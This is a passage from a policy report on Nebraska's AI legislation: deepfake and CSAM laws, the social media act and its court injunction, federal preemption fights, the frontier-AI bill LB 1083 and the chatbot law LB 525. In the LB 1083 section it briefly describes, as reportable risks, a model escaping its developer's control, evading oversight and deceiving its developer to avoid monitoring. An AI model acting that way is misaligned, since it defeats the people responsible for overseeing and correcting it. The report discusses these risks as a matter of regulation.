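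LB 383 also updates the definitions in the Exploited Children's Civil Remedy Act so that "visual depiction" includes altered and computer-generated images. That should make it easier for a child to sue over a deepfake.

### Election deepfakes

Nebraska's senators have been more hesitant about political deepfakes. LB 1203 (2024), which would have regulated AI in political advertising through the state's campaign disclosure law, died at the end of the session. Two resolutions, LR 362 and LR 412, proposed interim studies of the subject, though it is unclear whether either led to a hearing or a report. LB 615 (2025), another bill on political advertising, did not pass that year.

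A law against deepfakes of political candidates is harder to defend in court than the CSAM provisions. A legislature can ban obscene images of invented children because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Political speech has the strongest protection, and a fake video of a candidate does not lose it simply by being false, although the candidate may be able to sue for defamation. An exception for satire might make a law fairer, but officials would then have to judge a video's content, and courts are suspicious of laws that require such judgments.

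Supporters of such laws can reply that a campaign could still run the fake video, and the label would let voters know it was fake. A disclosure rule is therefore easier to justify than a ban, but the state would still be compelling the campaign to say something in its own advertisement.

### Rules for online platforms

The legislature passed two laws in 2025 that regulate platforms. They concern AI less directly, mainly through the algorithms that choose what young users see.

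LB 504, the Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, covers how companies design online services that minors use, including features that encourage minors to stay online longer. The legislature amended it in 2026 with LB 838.

The other law is the Parental Rights in Social Media Act, which makes up sections 26 to 30 of LB 383. It requires platforms to verify the age of anyone who wants to open an account, and to get a parent's express consent if that person is under 18. Platforms must also let parents read everything the minor posts, sends or receives, control the account's settings and limit the time spent on it. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Unlike the Data Privacy Act, the law also lets people harmed by a violation sue for damages.

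The act defines a social media platform as a website or app whose account holders can communicate with each other through posts. This excludes a chatbot that exchanges messages only with its user, and Nebraska deals with chatbots separately in LB 525. The act also exempts email, cloud storage, shopping sites, sites that mainly offer career opportunities, and sites such as Netflix that mostly show content their owners select.

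### NetChoice v. Hilgers

On May 14, 2026, exactly a year after LB 383 passed, NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, sued to block parts of the social media act. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the act as part of a long history of government efforts to restrict new kinds of expression, from books to video games, out of concern for minors. The suit does not challenge LB 383's CSAM provisions, and the court's decision does not affect them.

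On June 27, four days before the act was due to take effect, Judge John Gerrard of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska barred Hilgers from enforcing its requirements for age verification and parental consent while the case continues. The *Memorandum and Order* (2026) allows Hilgers to enforce the rest of the act, including parents' access to messages, "to the extent possible or practicable".

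The state argued that the act regulates contracts with minors, not speech. The Nebraska Attorney General added in the state's brief that the First Amendment "does not guarantee an audience with minors". Gerrard disagreed because the act applies only to sites where users communicate through posts. He compared the act to California's restriction on selling violent video games to minors, which also regulated a transaction to limit what minors could see. The Supreme Court struck down that restriction in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

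Gerrard next found that the act's coverage depends on a site's content, mainly because the act exempts career sites. A platform could escape the act by switching to career content, without changing its design or adding parental controls. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn to do so.

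The judge accepted that the state had evidence linking heavier social media use to depression, self-harm and eating disorders among adolescents. But that evidence focused on personalized, algorithmic feeds, and the act also covers sites without them, such as the blogging service Dreamwidth. He noted that the legislature could have written a law about addictive features. LB 504, which it passed in the same session, is closer to such a law.

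Gerrard also rejected the state's argument that it was supporting parents' authority. The Eighth Circuit had held in 2003 that a county could not restrict minors' access to violent video games for that purpose, even though parents could give permission. He did acknowledge, in Nebraska's favor, that the video game industry already had a rating system that worked fairly well, whereas the state had evidence that children get around existing parental controls by lying about their age.

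Gerrard said the two requirements would fail even under intermediate scrutiny, the more lenient test for laws that do not depend on the content of speech. So even if the state persuades the appeals court that he was wrong about the career exemption, it must also show that the requirements pass this test to revive them.

Gerrard left the rule on access to messages in place because it allows parents to monitor their children without requiring them to. Both sides had said little about the rule, and this part of the decision is less thoroughly argued than the rest. He found that the rule appeared narrowly tailored to the harms of unmonitored use, although he had noted earlier that the state's mental health expert cited no scientific evidence about parental monitoring. The rule may also be hard to apply without the consent process, because it is unclear how else a platform should confirm that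 an adult who asks to read a teenager's messages is the parent.

Calvert (2026), in *Another Parental-Consent Statute, Another Injunction*, points out that the act would also have burdened parents, who would have had to give up some privacy to prove their age. He also objects that the state, not parents, would have set the default age for opening an account. He advises legislators to draft narrowly and to present evidence that the speech they restrict causes the harm. This advice fits the ruling, but other courts have been more receptive to such laws. Nebraska modeled its act on Tennessee's and Louisiana's. One federal court refused to block Tennessee's law, while another permanently barred Louisiana from enforcing its law against certain NetChoice members.

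By July 10, Hilgers planned to ask the Eighth Circuit to allow immediate enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Nebraska Will Ask Appeals Court To Lift Block On Parental Consent Law* (2026). MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026) reports that NetChoice appealed to the same court on July 24, challenging the part of the ruling that left parents' access to messages in force. In October the state was still urging the court to lift the block, arguing that the First Amendment does not protect speech with minors without their parents' consent, according to MediaPost's *Nebraska Battles Tech Industry Over Social Media Restrictions* (2026). No decision from the appeals court was known by late 2026.

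## State officials and federal preemption, 2023 to 2026

Congress could undo much of Nebraska's AI legislation through preemption. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all.

A president cannot preempt state law by executive order, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) explains. The president can use an order to tell the Justice Department to sue a state, put conditions on federal money that the administration controls, or direct agencies to use powers they already have. The state's law stays in force unless a court blocks it or the state backs down.

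### The 2023 letter on CSAM

In 2023 Attorney General Mike Hilgers joined a coalition of 54 attorneys general who wrote to Congress, asking it to set up a commission on how people use AI to exploit children and to extend federal restrictions on child sexual abuse material to AI-made images. South Carolina led the letter and Nebraska was one of four co-sponsors, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Mike Hilgers Urges Congress to Study AI*.

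The letter dealt with much the same kinds of images that LB 383 later covered in state law. Hilgers could support both because federal and state crimes can cover the same image.

### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the US House passed President Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Nebraska had just passed LB 383 and LB 371, its laws on AI-made sexual images, and critics feared the moratorium would apply to such laws. When Governor Jim Pillen held a signing ceremony on May 30, a reporter asked Hilgers and his office whether the federal bill would affect the new laws. They were unsure, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska's Pillen among 17 Republican governors to oppose congressional AI moratorium* (2025).

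Pillen publicly opposed the moratorium in June by signing a letter to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. The governors supported the rest of the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but not a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens. They also objected that Congress was "burying" the provision without proper public debate, according to *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*, from the Arkansas Governor's Office. In a post on X, Pillen wrote that AI could be a grave threat to children and that "state leaders know best how to strike this balance".

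The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium and passed the rest of the bill on July 1. Not all of the 99 senators opposed every form of preemption. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove the provision, had briefly agreed to a deal that would have kept a moratorium but exempted state laws on children's online safety.

That autumn, members of Congress considered adding a similar ban to a military funding bill. On November 25, 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose it, and Hilgers was apparently not among them. *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), gives the full list, which includes Nevada but not Nebraska. *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025), from the Department of Justice in North Carolina, one of the four states that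 led the letter, also lists Nevada and not Nebraska. A separate NAAG summary (2025) lists "NE" instead of "NV" but otherwise matches the longer lists, so someone probably confused the two abbreviations. Whether Hilgers signed an earlier letter from attorneys general, in May 2025, is unconfirmed.

Congress left the ban out of the military bill, the second time that year it had rejected a moratorium, according to Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025).

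### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the US attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*, tied some federal funding to states' compliance.

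Pillen welcomed the order. According to a summary of Nebraska Examiner reporting in *Research Note*, published by the Platte Institute, a Nebraska policy group, he said the order did "not appear to be as sweeping or disruptive as some had feared" and noted that it preserved states' power to ban AI-generated CSAM. Senator John Cavanaugh said that Trump's "ban on states regulating AI only serves billionaire tech CEOs". Senator Wendy DeBoer, who had introduced LB 371, saw no conflict between the order and her law and expected the law to remain in effect.

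The word "ban" overstates what an executive order can do, though the threat of a lawsuit or a loss of funding may have a similar effect on a cautious legislature. Cavanaugh also had more reason to worry than Pillen. His LB 615, on political deepfakes, did not concern children, and the Platte Institute thought such a bill was more likely to draw the task force's attention. DeBoer's law protects adults as well as children, so an exemption for child safety would not fully cover it. Her better argument is that the order could not repeal LB 371. The federal government would have to persuade a judge that the law was invalid.

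Pillen's two positions are compatible if his concern was to protect laws like LB 383. The moratorium might have overridden that law for a decade, but the order could not. In the letter Pillen signed in June, however, the governors argued more broadly that states should act as "laboratories of democracy" and complained that Congress was acting without enough debate. Trump's order pursued a single national standard with no vote in Congress. On those grounds Pillen should have objected to the order too, or at least explained why it was different, but his stated reason covers only CSAM.

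The child safety exemption he relied on applies to the preemption law that the order asks officials to draft, but the order's instructions to the litigation task force contain no matching exemption.

### LB 1083 and the largest AI developers

The first real test in Nebraska was the Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026), which Senator Tanya Storer, a Republican, introduced with Senator Carolyn Bosn on January 15, 2026. The bill would have applied to two kinds of company.

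The bill defined a large frontier developer as one with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large chatbot provider had at least $25 million in revenue and a chatbot that minors were likely to use, with at least one million monthly active users. The last figure is ten million in the committee's summary but one million in the bill's text.

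Both would have had to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. A developer's plan had to cover catastrophic risks, which the bill defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident had to involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
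- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user

The plan had to cover how the developer decided that a model was dangerous, what it did in response, how it used outside evaluators and how it protected unreleased models from theft. It also had to cover models the developer used only internally, including the chance that one would get around oversight. Chatbot providers had to explain how they assessed and reduced the risk of serious physical or psychological harm to minors.

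The bill set no minimum standard for any of this, so a company could have written a weak plan and complied with it. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, defended that choice at the bill's hearing on February 9. He argued that most legislators lack the expertise to write technical rules and that the state could still hold companies "to their own promises". Companies would also have had to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, so outsiders could have seen which plans were weak. The bill would have barred companies from making materially false statements about their risks or compliance, but allowed them to redact trade secrets.

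Frontier developers would have had to report a critical safety incident to the attorney general within 15 days of discovering it. One example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have had 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Reportable incidents also included a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Every three months, large developers would have sent the attorney general confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

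The bill would have let employees sue a company that punished them for reporting a danger. Otherwise, only the attorney general could have enforced it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers and $50,000 for large chatbot providers. Unlike LB 642, it gave companies no right to fix a violation before facing enforcement.

No one spoke against LB 1083 at the hearing. Hilgers had apparently not signed the November letter, but two months after Trump's order his office testified in favor of a state law on frontier AI. Storer told the committee that the bill complied with the order because the order let states protect minors, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. That was a good argument for the rules on chatbots, but the rules on weapons, cyberattacks and stolen models had no particular connection to children.

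Industry groups opposed the bill in writing. Tech Nebraska called it "overly broad" and warned that it could conflict with federal efforts, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots* (2026). Tech Nebraska also thought that letting the attorney general update the bill's definitions might violate the separation of powers. On March 18, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a national trade group, sent Storer a letter opposing the bill (CCIA, 2026).

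### The White House's contacts and the end of LB 1083

In April 2026, Axios reported that White House officials had spoken to lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to push for changes to Republican-led AI bills, including LB 1083. Sources familiar with the talks described them as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills. Storer did not respond to requests for comment.

A White House official told Axios that the administration was "eager to work with partners" who would help it carry out the president's national framework. Another source said the bills had come up in broader conversations about Trump's priorities. Neither denied the contacts took place.

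Axios also reported that the Nebraska bill, like Tennessee's, was narrowed to chatbots. This is accurate for the committee's version. The Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee voted 7 to 0 to send LB 1083 to the full legislature with an amendment, AM 2618, that replaced the bill's entire text with Senator Dave Murman's LB 939, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026). The amendment would have removed everything about frontier developers.

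But the legislature indefinitely postponed LB 1083 on April 17, and it never became law. FastDemocracy's *LB 1083* records that Storer had made it her priority bill on February 19, which normally improves a bill's chances of being debated. LegiScan's *NE LB1083* still lists the introduced version as the latest text, which suggests that the full legislature never adopted the committee's amendment.

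The White House's role in this is hard to establish. In Tennessee, the sponsor, Senator Ken Yager, told a committee on April 7 that he had amended his bill at the White House's suggestion. No Nebraska senator is known to have said anything similar, and the committee statement gives no reason for the change. *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, published by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, lists Nebraska among several states where frontier AI bills stalled or changed after federal pressure. The order of events is consistent with federal influence, but industry opposition or the senators' own interest in chatbots could also explain the change.

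Murman's replacement text would have required chatbot companies to put users' psychological well-being and privacy ahead of profit, and to verify ages to keep minors away from humanlike features. Users could have sued for $100 to $10,000 per incident. If the White House influenced the amendment, it got the rules on frontier developers removed, but the amendment also made the rules on chatbots much stricter.

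### LB 525 and chatbots

Nebraska's chatbot law began as LB 1185, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, which Senator Eliot Bostar introduced on January 21, 2026. The committee heard it on the same day as LB 1083, and Google and Tech Nebraska supported it. Senators then used an amendment, which FastDemocracy's *LB 1185* identifies as AM 2444, to add its provisions to LB 525, a farm data bill that Senator Mike Jacobson had introduced at Pillen's request. LB 525 passed 49-0 on April 10, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Ag privacy, AI protections for minors approved*, and Pillen signed it on April 14.

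The chatbot rules take effect on July 1, 2027. They apply to publicly available services that mainly simulate human conversation, with exceptions for business tools, voice assistants, bots limited to one narrow topic and features inside other kinds of software. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) also excludes customer service bots, which the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) does not. But senators widened the definition of an operator to cover anyone who offers a service. Bostar's original bill covered only companies that both developed a service and offered it to the public.

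If a chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. For account holders under 18 the operator must always disclose this, either with a permanent notice or at the start of each session and at least every three hours. An operator may not give minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

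- producing sexually explicit images or urging the minor to engage in sexual conduct
- making statements that sexually objectify the minor
- claiming to be human or sentient
- simulating emotional dependence or romance

Operators must offer privacy and account controls to minors and to the parents of children under 13. Parents of teenagers get related tools "as appropriate based on relevant risks".

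These protections apply only if the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, that the account holder is a minor. The law does not require age verification, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 may get none of them. This is a gap, but a federal judge blocked parts of Nebraska's social media act, including its requirement to verify ages.

All operators must have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm, including reasonable efforts to refer them to a crisis service. An operator may not knowingly and intentionally program a chatbot to state explicitly that it is designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care. This ban does not seem to cover a chatbot that claims to be a therapist when no one programmed it to do so. The law also does not stop a chatbot from discussing a child's depression, although Mary Pipher, a clinical psychologist, had told the committee that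 children who use chatbots as therapists are likely to be in trouble.

Only the attorney general can sue under the chatbot act, though the office may seek damages on behalf of people harmed. The penalty is at least $1,000 per violation, capped at $500,000 per operator. If a company failed to give the notice to 2,000 minors and a court counted each as one violation, the minimum penalty would be $2 million without the cap. The cap would reduce it to $500,000, or $250 per child, which is a small sum for the largest AI companies. But the act gives companies no right to cure, so they can be penalized even if they fix a violation.

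Wham (2026), in *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation*, praised the bill's clear scope and specific duties and recommended it to other states. The article appeared on a site run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had opposed LB 1083 five months earlier.

The rest of LB 525 is the Agricultural Data Privacy Act, which makes farmers the owners of data from their land and equipment and bars companies that handle the data from selling it without the farmer's written consent. The attorney general can seek $1,000 per violation. Companies have 45 days after a notice to fix problems with security or contract terms, but this grace period doesn't cover unauthorized sales.

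### Preemption bills in late 2026

LB 525 fits the exemption for child safety that Pillen and Storer pointed to, but a bill in Congress could override part of the law. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), would preempt state laws on several kinds of online harm to minors, including harm from AI chatbots, according to The Islands' Sounder (2026). On May 26, 2026, six weeks after Pillen signed LB 525, Nebraska joined a letter from 44 attorneys general opposing the KIDS Act.

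This is the clearest evidence of Hilgers's position on preemption. The coalition preferred the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which includes provisions to preserve state enforcement, NAAG reported, so it did not oppose all federal law. Congress had still not passed that bill by November 4, when 45 attorneys general urged its leaders to do so (Jeter, 2026, *45 State and Territory Attorneys General Press Congress to Protect Kids Online*).

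Other proposals cover AI more generally. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If Storer reintroduced LB 1083, the federal bill would probably block its rules on frontier developers, although the federal requirements would partly overlap with them. LB 525 seems less likely to be preempted because it regulates the services companies offer rather than how they develop models.

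Senate negotiators were working on a more ambitious draft in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Its effect on Nebraska's laws would depend on how it defines a state AI law. A narrow definition might exclude the Data Privacy Act, for example, because that act never mentions AI.

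In a September 24 letter, 26 attorneys general called on Congress to regulate AI immediately and leave state laws in place. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) does not list Nebraska among the signatories. Hilgers may have had other reasons not to sign, since the letter also called for international cooperation to slow AI development. But he has apparently twice stayed out of a general campaign against AI preemption, while joining one about children.

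Neither Pillen nor Hilgers is known to have commented on the June or September drafts, and no law preempting state AI rules was known to have passed by late 2026. Storer sponsored the LR 421 interim study. Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* gives the study's purpose as determining what Nebraska should do about AI's risks to public safety, the subject the committee had cut from her bill.
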